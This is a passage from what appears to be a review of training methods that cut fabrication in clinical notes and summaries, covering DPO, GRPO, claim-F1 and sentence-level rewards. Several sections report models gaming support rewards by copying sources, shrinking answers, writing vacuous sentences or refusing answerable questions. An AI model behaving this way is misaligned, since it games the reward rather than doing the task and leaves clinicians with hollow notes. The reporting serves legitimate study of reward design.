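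The amount of damage seemed to matter. For the smallest model, false names and values with light paraphrasing gave a support rate of 0.77. The same swaps with heavy paraphrasing gave 0.71, slightly worse than using no damaged texts. Lakara and colleagues suggest that when the two texts differ too much, the model learns the style of the better one instead of its faithfulness. The differences are close to the noise in the scores, but the explanation fits how DPO works.

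### Correcting a faulty summary

The errors a strong model inserts may not resemble those the model in training makes. The alternative is to let a model write a faulty summary and then correct it. Mishra and colleagues also tried this, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to correct a small model's summaries. A doctor and two medical students checked ten samples. They found 52% of GPT-4's additions useful but only 12% of its deletions, and they preferred its corrected version to the faulty original 27% of the time. If that holds for the rest of the data, most of the pairs had the wrong text marked as better. Llama 2 scored worse after DPO on these pairs than after SFT alone (its medical-term score fell from 35.5 to 33.0), although the older GPT-2 improved.

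Seethakantha and colleagues, whose SFT result appeared in the previous section, built pairs from the model's own drafts. Their method, HDSR-PL, works as follows:

1. The model summarises a hospital stay for the patient.
2. A hallucination detector marks passages that the source may not support.
3. The model revises the draft with the marks in view.
4. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing or reaches a fixed limit.
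5. DPO trains the model on the first draft as the worse text and the revised version as the better one.

The revision prompt matters most for coverage. It instructs the model to remove or correct marked text that the source doesn't support, and to keep marked text that is accurate. It also instructs the model to look for missing symptoms, procedures, medicines, vital signs and test results, and to add any that are clinically important. A revised summary can therefore contain more claims than the draft.

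Permission to keep marked text also matters because the detector behind the best result is poor. MedCat links medical terms to standard concepts and can flag those in the summary that have no match in the source. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested this approach on generated summaries, only 3.4% of its flags matched a hallucination marked by annotators, and it found 20% of the hallucinations. Deleting everything it flagged would produce the worst kind of deletion pairs, because most deletions would remove text that annotators had not marked as hallucinated.

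### Results of HDSR-PL

The task, test set and labelling protocol came from Hegselmann and colleagues' study of cleaned patient letters, which used records from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston collection. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, two clinicians labelled each summary without knowing which system had written it and settled their disagreements. They also rated each summary's quality from 1 to 5. Seethakantha and colleagues do not give the number of summaries per system, but the test set has 20 hospital stays, and the published ratings are consistent with both clinicians rating 20 summaries per system.

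| System | Hallucinations | Unsupported additions | Contradicted facts | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 29 | 21 | 8 | 3.23 |
| SFT on clinicians' text | 57 | 50 | 7 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 29 | 2 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCat | 25 | 24 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Revision with a prompted detector | 22 | 17 | 5 | 3.95 |
| Preference training, MedCat pairs | 15 | 7 | 8 | 3.90 |

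The three revision rows show summaries that the untrained model revised during generation. Preference training makes that extra step unnecessary and produced the fewest hallucinations, 48% fewer than the prompted model.

Training the model to imitate clinicians (the SFT row) raised unsupported procedures from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8, while contradictions hardly changed. It also raised fluency from 4.05 to 4.53 and coherence from 3.83 to 4.43. The model had picked up the clinicians' style along with their unsupported details. HDSR-PL's count is 74% lower than the SFT model's, but the comparison with the prompted model is fairer because SFT made hallucination worse.

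The fall from 29 to 15 could be due to chance. If errors occurred independently, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. Errors tend to cluster in a few summaries, which makes a chance result more likely. Seethakantha and colleagues also report preference-training results for only the better of their two detectors.

The evidence from smaller models is mixed. Hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion, a difference that could easily be chance. A single clinician counted these errors. Language models rated the summaries' quality, and the relevance scores they gave rose from 4.20 to 4.30 for Llama and from 4.48 to 4.63 for Gemma. Such small changes are little evidence about coverage, because judges without a list of facts are poor at noticing omissions.

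### Whether the trained model wrote less

The HDSR-PL paper reports neither the length of the summaries nor a count of omitted facts in its main results or appendix, so the relevance rating is the nearest substitute. In the protocol of Hegselmann and colleagues, a 5 means that the summary includes every key point, ratings of 4, 3 and 2 mean that it misses one, two and three key points respectively, and a 1 means that it misses more than three. The average rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90, whereas it would have fallen if the model had merely learned to write less. If the clinicians kept to the scale, the average summary went from missing roughly 1.8 key points to missing roughly 1.1.

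This is fairly good evidence that coverage improved over the prompted model. But the instructions are to judge whether the summary contains "all and only" the important points, so a rater might also reward the removal of trivia. The original annotators agreed only moderately on relevance when they used the scale, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement). The scale also counts at most three missing points.

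The comparison with revised summaries is less favourable. Revision without a detector had the highest relevance, 4.20, and 31 hallucinations. Across the next three rows of the table, hallucinations fall to 25, 22 and 15, and relevance falls to 4.13, 3.95 and 3.90. A trade-off between the two would produce this pattern. Plausibly, the instruction to add missing facts raised coverage, and the detector and the preference training then reduced fabrications but also lowered coverage somewhat. The differences in relevance are small enough to be due to chance. Training on pairs from revision without a detector would have helped to separate the two effects.

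Preference training reduced unsupported additions from 21 to 7 but left contradictions at 8. The model apparently learned to add less information from outside the source, but there is no sign that it learned to read the source more accurately. In the test summaries, revision with MedCat cut contradictions from 8 to 1 but left unsupported additions at about the same level.

The detector may explain part of this. MedCat checks whether a term appears in the source, so it can flag a drug the source never mentions but not a wrong instruction for a drug that the source does mention. Pairs it helped select would favour texts that keep to the source's vocabulary, which would reduce additions but do little about contradictions.

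The number of contradictions did not change, but it is too small to show that the model wrote as much as before. A model that writes less has fewer chances to contradict the source, yet even if this one had written 30% fewer claims of every kind, the expected number of contradictions would be between five and six, and eight or more would still occur about one time in five.

Length also matters when comparing models. GPT-5, which received only the prompt, had 36 hallucinations, more than the prompted Llama, but its relevance rating was much higher, at 4.08. It may have written longer summaries with more claims, both supported and unsupported. Because the study counts hallucinations per summary, not per claim, one cannot tell from these figures which model had the higher support rate.

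### Choosing between two drafts

A developer can also skip the correction, sample two texts and mark one as better. What the model learns then depends on the criterion for "better". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, trained seven models on general preference data, in which people and models had marked one answer as better overall. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters. They attribute this to labels that favor fluent, confident answers whether or not they are true.

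Their remedy, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or not, swaps any pair in which a non-factual answer was preferred to a factual one, and requires a larger margin when only one answer is factual. All seven models hallucinated less after F-DPO than after standard DPO. The labelling prompt also counts answers as non-factual if they are vague or miss critical facts, which limits how much a model can gain by being evasive. The models answered from memory without a source, so the experiment shows the harm that bad labels can do but doesn't test grounding.

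Clinical texts have their own labelling problems. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) points out that medical reports mix important findings with differences in wording that have no clinical meaning, and that plain DPO doesn't separate the two. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) addresses a bias towards omission. Radiologists' reports leave out some findings that are visible on the X-ray, so a generated report that correctly mentions such a finding can be labelled the worse text in its pair.

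Two reasonable criteria can give opposite labels. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a language model compared two systems' summaries of 200 hospital admissions, once on the supported facts they had omitted and once on the supported facts they had added. Both comparisons had a clear winner for 135 admissions, and the winners differed for 102 of these.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, took more care than most to ensure that the summaries in each pair differed only in how well the source supported them. They used one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. For each source, they paired the model's two most probable summaries, or its most probable summary and a simpler draft, so that the two texts were nearly identical. Two support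 checkers scored each summary, and the researchers trained on the pair only if both checkers scored the same summary higher.

All four trained models wrote summaries that were better supported by their sources, according to a held-out checker. On news articles, the score for BART, an older summariser, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while the score for Llama 3.2 rose only from 86.1 to 88.7. Training also worked better when the two summaries in each pair were similar. BART's score reached only 72.0 when it trained on pairs with a similarity of 35% instead of 94%.

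But the summaries seem to have lost detail. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the overall quality of summaries for 500 sources from each dataset. In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, it preferred the summaries from before preference training more often than those from after. When they asked for reasons, they found that the preferred summaries had more detail and that the trained models wrote more abstractly, leaving out details that risked being wrong. They describe some of those details as unnecessary, but nobody counted how many were relevant and supported.

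Similar wording therefore doesn't guarantee similar content. If one draft says "three people were injured on Tuesday" and an otherwise identical draft says "people were injured", the vaguer one has fewer details for a support checker to reject. If the vaguer draft is preferred often enough, DPO will train the model to be vague, even though the two drafts share most of their words. (DPO can also push a model towards copying the source, which a support checker will not penalise either.) To prevent vagueness from being rewarded, the label has to depend on what each draft leaves out as well as on what it gets wrong.

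## Rewarding a model for supported sentences

With preference pairs, the developer chooses the texts before training starts. Reinforcement learning scores texts that the model writes during training, so the model can find ways to raise the score that nobody put in the data. The simplest score for reducing fabrications is the support rate. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a source, such as a transcript or a question with retrieved passages, and samples several answers, often eight.
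2. A support checker estimates, for each sentence, the probability that the source supports it. A sentence at 50% or above counts as supported.
3. The reward for an answer is the share of its sentences that count as supported.
4. GRPO makes every token of the above-average answers more likely and every token of the others less likely.

Suppose a model drafts four notes for one consultation. The transcript supports 14 of 18 sentences in the first note, 10 of 12 in the second, all 5 in the third, and the only sentence in the fourth. If the reward is the fraction of sentences supported, the notes score 0.78, 0.83, 1 and 1, which GRPO turns into weights of −1.26, −0.70, +0.98 and +0.98. Training then discourages the note with the most supported sentences most strongly, and gives the one-sentence note the same weight as the five-sentence one.

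The number of relevant facts in the transcript appears nowhere in this calculation, so an omission costs nothing. Adding a correct sentence often earns nothing either. If $S$ of a note's $n$ sentences have support, one more sentence with probability $p$ of support raises the expected reward only when

$$\frac{S+p}{n+1} > \frac{S}{n}, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \frac{S}{n}$$

Adding a sentence to a note with a support rate of 83% therefore helps only if that sentence is more than 83% likely to be supported. At a support rate of 95% the threshold is 95%, and at 100% no addition can help. This threshold rises as the model improves, regardless of how harmful an error is, whereas the one in the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues is fixed.

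### Earlier signs in news summarisation

A model can also raise its support rate by copying. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying alone achieves in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They sorted news headlines by the share of their words that came from the article, split them into quarters, and trained a summariser on each quarter without trying to make it more faithful. The model trained on the least copied headlines took 50% of its words from the article, and human raters judged 72% of its headlines faithful. The model trained on the most copied headlines took 87% of its words from the article, and raters judged 89% of its headlines faithful.

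The four models' results form a curve of faithfulness against copying, which can be used to judge other methods. Two methods designed to reduce fabrication scored 87% and 86% for faithfulness, up from 83% for an ordinary summariser. But they also copied more, and the curve gives roughly 88% at their levels of copying. A third method, which selected the least copied headline that a trained checker accepted, did beat the curve. It scored 84%, compared with about 82% on the curve at the same level of copying.

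Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a checker's verdict as a reward. Their models wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and the checker judged each summary as a whole. A second term in the reward kept the model close to its original version. With a weak second term, the share of summaries the checker accepted rose from 64% to 95%, while average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words. With a stronger one, acceptance reached only 83%, but summaries averaged 20.1 words. By the end of training, their smallest model wrote summaries half as long as the reference.

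Roit and colleagues inspected 60 summaries whose verdict had flipped during training, mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one. In one summary, the model still mentioned that two people had been arrested but left out that they were suspected of manslaughter.

Human raters nevertheless preferred the shorter summaries. The share they considered fully supported rose from 27% to 57%, and the share that captured the important information rose from 62% to 78%. The training data probably explain this. Raters found full support for only 24% of the BBC's own summary sentences, so a model that imitated them produced many fabricated details that could be removed. Shortening a one-sentence summary also omits few important facts, compared with shortening a note that should contain twenty.

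### Why copying raises the reward

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of reward for long answers based on retrieved passages. They trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 3,689 questions and tested them on five question sets, three of which they had not used in training. The prompt told the models to write in their own words. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more that also appear in the passages, and call all other sentences authored.

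Copied sentences are unsupported much less often than authored ones. When the untrained Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need several sentences, the checker found 4.2% of its copied sentences unsupported and 15.3% of its authored ones. On ELI5, a set of broader questions, the rates were 3.0% and 23.9%. People who labelled another collection of answers by hand also found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of authored ones, so the checker isn't simply biased towards familiar wording.

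This gap determines what copying does to the reward. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ authored, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the support rates of the two kinds. The number of supported sentences is $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$. Dividing by $n$ and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the copied share gives

$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the ASQA figures, $R = 0.847 + 0.111\rho$. The average reward is 0.847 for an answer with no copied sentences, 0.891 for one with two copied sentences out of five, and 0.958 for one made entirely of copied sentences. On ELI5, going from no copied sentences to only copied sentences raises the average reward from 0.761 to 0.970. The reward rises even though the sentences the model writes itself become no more reliable. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so even a small advantage from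 copying can matter when the sampled answers have similar scores.

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. All figures below are for ASQA, and all but the word counts are percentages. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's answer, so it is the closest measure of coverage in the table.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
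|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO almost maximised the reward, but the answers became much worse. They lost four fifths of their length and about two fifths of their correct short answers. By the end, 81% of answers had no authored sentences. Copying alone can't explain the whole rise in reward, because fully copied answers would average only 95.8 at the original support rates. The model must also have become more selective about which sentences it kept.

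Llama-3.1-8B raised the same reward differently, by shortening its answers to about eight words and copying almost nothing. Its most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It earned a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5. Pham and colleagues call such sentences vacuous, meaning that the checker accepts them even when given only the question.

### What penalties and preference pairs change

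A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. With this penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled, and answers became shorter and emptier. The original model already refused some questions and wrote some empty sentences, so a small shift in probabilities is probably enough to make both more common.

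At its usual strength, the penalty is also weak compared with the reward. In theory, the best model under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. Pham and colleagues used the common setting $\beta = 0.04$. For a five-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence, $R$ is 0.8. Removing that sentence raises $R$ to 1, and $e^{0.2/0.04}$ is about 148, so the odds of the shorter answer over the longer one would rise about 148-fold. A larger $\beta$ would reduce both this factor and the gain in support, much as the stronger anchor did for Roit and colleagues. Pham and colleagues didn't train with other values, so their results don't show whether some middle setting gives an acceptable balance.

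The copy penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the share of copied words, by just enough to cancel the average advantage of a copied sentence. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused 64.5% of the ASQA questions and 95% of the ELI5 questions. A refusal copies nothing, so it avoids the penalty. The checker must also have accepted most refusals, or the average reward could not have reached 92. The model was asked what Linux is and why it is popular, and it replied that the passages did not contain the answer, although one explained that Linux is an operating system and another described it as secure, fast and reliable. The smaller Qwen model refused less often under this penalty, and the two Llama models mostly wrote shorter answers instead.

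DPO did less damage. Pham and colleagues paired answers that the untrained model had written and marked the one with the higher support rate as better. The trained model copied more and wrote about a quarter less. They then restricted the pairs to answers with nearly equal copying and almost the same number of sentences, yet copying still rose from 38.8% to 44.9% and length still fell by about a fifth. Matching can't remove every difference that favours the passages' wording. Among authored sentences, the checker accepted 91% of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 75% of the third that least did. (*Learning to Reason for Factuality* matches pairs for length, to within about 10%, because better-supported answers tend to be shorter. For reinforcement learning, it adds a term for detail to the reward.)

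### Authored-Sentence Credit

Part of the problem is that GRPO scores each answer as a whole. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported authored sentences and one fabrication. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, so GRPO makes every sentence in the first answer more likely, including the copied one, and every sentence in the second less likely, including the two good ones. We can see the effect in samples from the untrained models, counting only sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed. It would have made 72% of the copied sentences more likely, barely below the 76% for authored sentences that were supported and not vacuous.

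The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences instead. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- fewer than half of its words are copied;
- the checker does not accept it from the question alone;
- the checker accepts it from the passages.

A sentence's credit rises with the checker's confidence. If the checker gives it a probability $p$ above 0.5, the sentence earns $1 - \ln p/\ln 0.5$, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 0.49 at 0.7, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. ASC then subtracts the mean credit from each sentence's credit and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated over all sentences in all the sampled answers. In the example with two answers, if each passing sentence earns full credit, the four good sentences get +0.71 each, and the copied sentence and the fabrication get −1.41 each. A sentence that fails any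 test gets the lowest score, whichever answer it appears in.

Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the share of unsupported authored sentences by a median of 38%, as measured by a judge model not used in training. It also raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%, as measured by a separate checker. The next table gives averages over the five question sets for Qwen3.5-9B. Like ASC, the sentence reward gives each sentence its own score and compares sentences individually, but it tests only for support.

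| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 97 | 5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 83 | 23% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 29 | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 92 | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate in the table and the least useful answers. The sentence reward gets close to ASC on errors, but it increased copying for all four models on every question set. Copying rose above the untrained model's level when the copy test was removed, and removing the vacuity test raised the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions, from 3.7% to 7.5%.

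Human annotators also found fewer errors after ASC, but the reduction was smaller than the one the judge model found. They judged 33.2% of 250 sentences from Llama-3.1-8B's original ELI5 answers to be unsupported, compared with 24.8% of 250 sentences from its answers after ASC. That is a reduction of about a quarter, whereas the judge model found a 38% reduction for the same model and questions. The human sample is small enough that both figures could be right. When annotators compared whole answers, they preferred ASC's in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, and called the rest ties.

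The 46% increase in supported sentences overstates how much information the answers gained. It counts only authored sentences, so a model that rewrites a copied sentence in its own words raises the count without adding a fact. Pham and colleagues also had a judge split reference answers into key points and count how many each of the model's answers conveyed. This measure of coverage rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%, and it fell to 42.0% with the KL penalty and 31.4% with the copy penalty. On ClapNQ, where every question has an answer in its passage, ASC raised coverage from 77% to 82% on average. ClapNQ is the set most like note writing, since a transcript normally contains what the note needs.

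ASC therefore avoids losing coverage but doesn't reward it. For the man with the cough, "he drives a bus" would pass all three tests and earn as much as "he has twice coughed up blood". A sentence that rewords an earlier one would also earn credit again. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found a similar problem when they rewarded a model for each faithful step in its reasoning. The model added correct steps that contributed no information, and they had to penalise sentences that kept returning to the same earlier one.

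The near disappearance of refusals also has a drawback. About 85% of the original model's refusals were on questions that the passages did not answer. ASC answered most of those questions, and a judge usually preferred the original model's refusal to ASC's answer. A note writer that did the same might fill in a family history that nobody had discussed.

### Whether copying is a fault in a clinical note

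Pham and colleagues treat copying as a failure because the prompt asked for original wording and because a copied sentence gives no evidence that the model can write accurately. A doctor cares more about whether the note is right, and gains nothing if the model rewords "10 mg twice a day" from the transcript. Pham and colleagues say that a plain support reward suits applications that need quotations. But the reward would still have its other effects, and a 14-word note is useless even if it quotes the transcript accurately.

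Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy, and recommend this for medicine because a reader can check copied text against the source. They used DPO with 365 training examples, preferring answers that reuse the source's wording. On FaithEval, a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, their version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of questions correctly, against 80.2% for the best competing method. Copying may not explain all of the gain, because most of their training examples came from FaithEval and, where the correct answer was known, they attached it to the better text in a pair and attached wrong answers to some of the worse ones. They also chose texts for support, copying, relevance and fluency, but did not measure what the texts left out.

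Exact wording matters most when the patient's words are the finding, as when a patient describes suicidal thoughts or refuses a treatment, but quoting has drawbacks even then. Piscitello, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Clinicians Use Quotations in Goals of Care Notes?*, call quoting patients controversial because quotation marks can make a record more accurate but can also cast doubt on what the patient said. Participants in the study behind *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* raised the same two points. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* gives the example of a chart that quotes a patient as having "the sugars", which conveys no more than "diabetes" and sounds mocking.

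Copied text can also be wrong. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) had clinicians check generated summaries of hospital stays. One summary copied the line "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. Adams et al. also found that standard support checkers relied too heavily on how much of a summary was copied, so a reward based on such a checker could reinforce this kind of error. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) finds that news summaries built from the source's own sentences can misrepresent it too.

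Conversations make this more likely because people correct themselves. The patient with the sore knee might say that she takes ibuprofen, then mention ten minutes later that she stopped last week. The checker in Pham and colleagues' reward splits long sources into chunks and keeps the highest score from any chunk, so it would probably accept "she takes ibuprofen", copied or reworded, based on the first remark alone. A reward for clinical notes needs a checker that also takes the later remark into account, which matters more than whether the note uses the patient's words.

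## Rewarding coverage together with support

If a reward measures only support, a model is not penalized for leaving facts out. Prompting for completeness does not reliably fix this. In the Formula 1 test of *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, prompting models for every supportable fact lowered average recall from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five models improved. Several groups have therefore built coverage into training.

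The most common choice of reward is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a consultation has $R$ relevant facts and a note makes $T$ claims. Suppose also that $S$ of the claims are correct and that each of these states a different relevant fact. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2S}{T+R}$$

The four drafts from the previous section had 14 of 18, 10 of 12, 5 of 5 and 1 of 1 sentences supported. If the consultation has 20 relevant facts, their F1 scores are 0.74, 0.63, 0.40 and 0.10, so the fullest draft now scores highest and the one-sentence draft lowest.

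One more claim with probability $p$ of being correct and relevant raises the expected F1 when

$$p > \frac{S}{T+R} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

For a note with 15 correct claims out of 18, this cut-off is 39%, whereas rewarding the support rate alone sets it at 83%. F1 can't exceed 1, so the cut-off never rises above 50%. A model trained on F1 can therefore gain by stating things that are more likely wrong than right, which is unsuitable for a doctor who considers one fabrication as bad as four lost facts. A weighted version, $F_{0.5}$, gives precision more weight and raises the maximum cut-off to 80%.

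### Claim F1 as the reward for clinical notes

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, tried the plain F1 at Oracle Health, a medical software company. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write notes from consultations, so the model had a source. They scored the notes with DocLens, but took the list of facts from the conversation instead of from a doctor's note:

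1. Before training, GPT-4o lists the facts in each conversation, and the developers store the list.
2. The model writes three notes for a conversation.
3. GPT-4o splits each note into claims, then measures precision against the conversation and recall against the stored list.
4. The reward is ten times the F1 of the two.
5. GRPO trains the model on these rewards.

Some runs also used a gate that set the reward to zero if F1 was below 0.6. Suppose three notes have F1 scores of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.75. Without the gate, their rewards differ from the group average by −1.2, +0.3 and +0.8. With it, the differences are −4.8, +2.2 and +2.7, so training discourages the worst note much more strongly. If all three notes score below 0.6, their rewards are all zero and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

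Jhaveri and colleagues used 1,000 conversations, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They also tested the models on ACI-Bench, which they had not used in training.

| Test and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, original model | 84.4% | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| Test set, GRPO, three epochs | 89.9% | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| Test set, GRPO with gate, two epochs | 89.9% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
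| ACI-Bench, original model | 88.6% | 65.2% | 75.3% |
| ACI-Bench, GRPO, three epochs | 90.8% | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| ACI-Bench, GRPO with gate, two epochs | 89.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |

Precision and recall both rose, which a model that merely wrote less could not achieve. Even so, the trained model still left out three of every ten listed facts. (An epoch is one pass through the training data. Jhaveri and colleagues credit the gate with saving an epoch, but they give no result for the ungated model after two epochs, so it may have been just as good by then.)

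The main weakness is that GPT-4o made the lists, split the notes and judged the matches during both training and testing, so the model may have learned what GPT-4o accepts.

Jhaveri and colleagues did use a different model, GPT-5, to compare the original and trained models' notes on ACI-Bench. GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and found fewer omissions in them, especially in the sections for the patient's account and the plan. For factuality, it chose the two models' notes almost equally often, though it listed fewer hallucinations in the trained model's notes. The comparison wasn't blind, because the prompt labelled the notes "Base" and "GRPO". Two evaluators agree that coverage improved, so the evidence for that is fairly good, but the evidence that fabrications fell is weaker.

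In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) explain why checking such a judge beforehand may not be enough. A judge can agree with doctors about ordinary notes and still overrate a rare kind of bad note. If training multiplies the odds of that kind by 100, it grows from 1% of notes to about half. A doctor who reviews a few dozen notes from the original model will probably miss it. The researchers, some of whom work at the clinical documentation company Abridge, therefore collect expert labels on notes that training against the judge would favour, with extra weight on the less probable ones. They use the labels to correct the judge before training the final model. In their experiment on clinical notes, this reduced exploitation of the judge's errors, whereas labels on the original model's notes did not.

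F1 may also fail to limit the length of notes. Jhaveri and colleagues give a formula that checks a note's claims against the conversation, but they describe a training loop that checks them against the stored list. If the claims are checked against the conversation, a model that copied the whole transcript would get a nearly perfect reward. GPT-5 judged the trained notes better on brevity, which suggests that this didn't happen, but it might with longer training.

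*SUMONE* (2026) presents a method for summarising an AI agent's past activity. The developers hide blocks of the history, and a second model, which they do not train, tries to reconstruct them using the summary. A judge scores each reconstruction for precision and recall, and the reward is the sum of the two scores minus a penalty for the summary's length. This method needs no list of facts. However, the precision score measures the reconstruction rather than the summary, so a mistake may come from the second model.

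Padding can also lower the hallucination rate without removing any fabrications. A note with 3 unsupported claims out of 18 has a rate of 17%, and adding 12 true but trivial claims lowers it to 10%. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, identifies this as a way to exploit a penalty on the hallucination rate. Its developers group similar claims and count only one from each group, which removes the benefit of repetition. They also make the weight of the factuality term depend on how well the answer does its main task.

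### Deleting unsupported text, then adding what is missing

A developer can also repair coverage without training, after the model has written its draft. Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *uMedSum* for radiology reports, patients' questions and the ACI-Bench consultations, all of which supply a source.

After a model drafts a summary, a support checker scores each sentence. The program keeps clearly supported sentences, deletes clearly unsupported ones, and splits uncertain ones into single facts, keeping only the facts that pass. To find omissions, it compares key sentences in the source with key phrases in the remaining summary. If a key sentence resembles none of the phrases, the program treats it as missing and inserts it, word for word, where it makes the text read most naturally. Copying the sentence avoids new fabrications at this step, although copied text can still cause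 errors out of context.

Nagar and colleagues tested the steps separately. The table shows their results for GPT-4 with examples in the prompt. Entailment measures support, and QuestEval estimates how much of the source's information the summary retains.

| Steps after the draft | Radiology: entailment | Radiology: QuestEval | Consultations: entailment | Consultations: QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
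| None | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Deletion | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Addition | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Deletion raised support and left QuestEval about the same. Adding sentences as well kept support high and raised QuestEval slightly. But in the consultations, a measure of word overlap with the doctors' own notes fell from 0.56 to 0.42, so the added sentences may not be the ones a doctor would choose.

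Two orthopaedic surgeons compared uMedSum's summaries with those GPT-4 wrote from a standard prompt. Among cases where either surgeon saw a fabrication or an omission, they preferred uMedSum's summary in 46% and GPT-4's in 8%. Nagar and colleagues describe this as a sixfold preference. The percentages would fit a total of 13 cases, with uMedSum preferred in six and GPT-4 in one. In the easier cases, the surgeons had no preference.

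One of their examples shows how the second step can fail. A chest X-ray report describes a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) and a feeding tube that staff need to push further in. GPT-4's draft includes the statement "No pneumothorax", and two of its other three statements also lack support. The program deleted all three and kept "Left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the base of the left lung. It had marked the sentence about the tube as important, but it found no key phrases in the three remaining words and reported that nothing was missing. The final summary is accurate but omits the pneumothorax and the tube. Nagar and colleagues suggest adding more text when the first step has deleted a lot.

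### Rewarding detail when the model answers from memory

In most research on joint rewards, the model gets no source. It answers a question from what it learned in pretraining, and an evaluator checks its claims against web pages or Wikipedia. Listing every relevant fact is harder for an open question than for a consultation, so these rewards use proxies for coverage.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta used a reward with three terms. If an answer makes $T$ claims and web searches support $S$ of them, the reward is

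$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu B$$

The first term is close to precision, but the extra 1 lowers the score of very short answers. An answer consisting of one correct claim scores 0.5, and one consisting of ten scores 0.91. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

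The weight $\lambda$ determines how doubtful a claim can be and still raise the expected reward. Take an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, leaving the judge aside. When $\lambda$ is 0, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim is at least 73% likely to be supported. This threshold falls to 72% when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and to 65% when it is 0.1.

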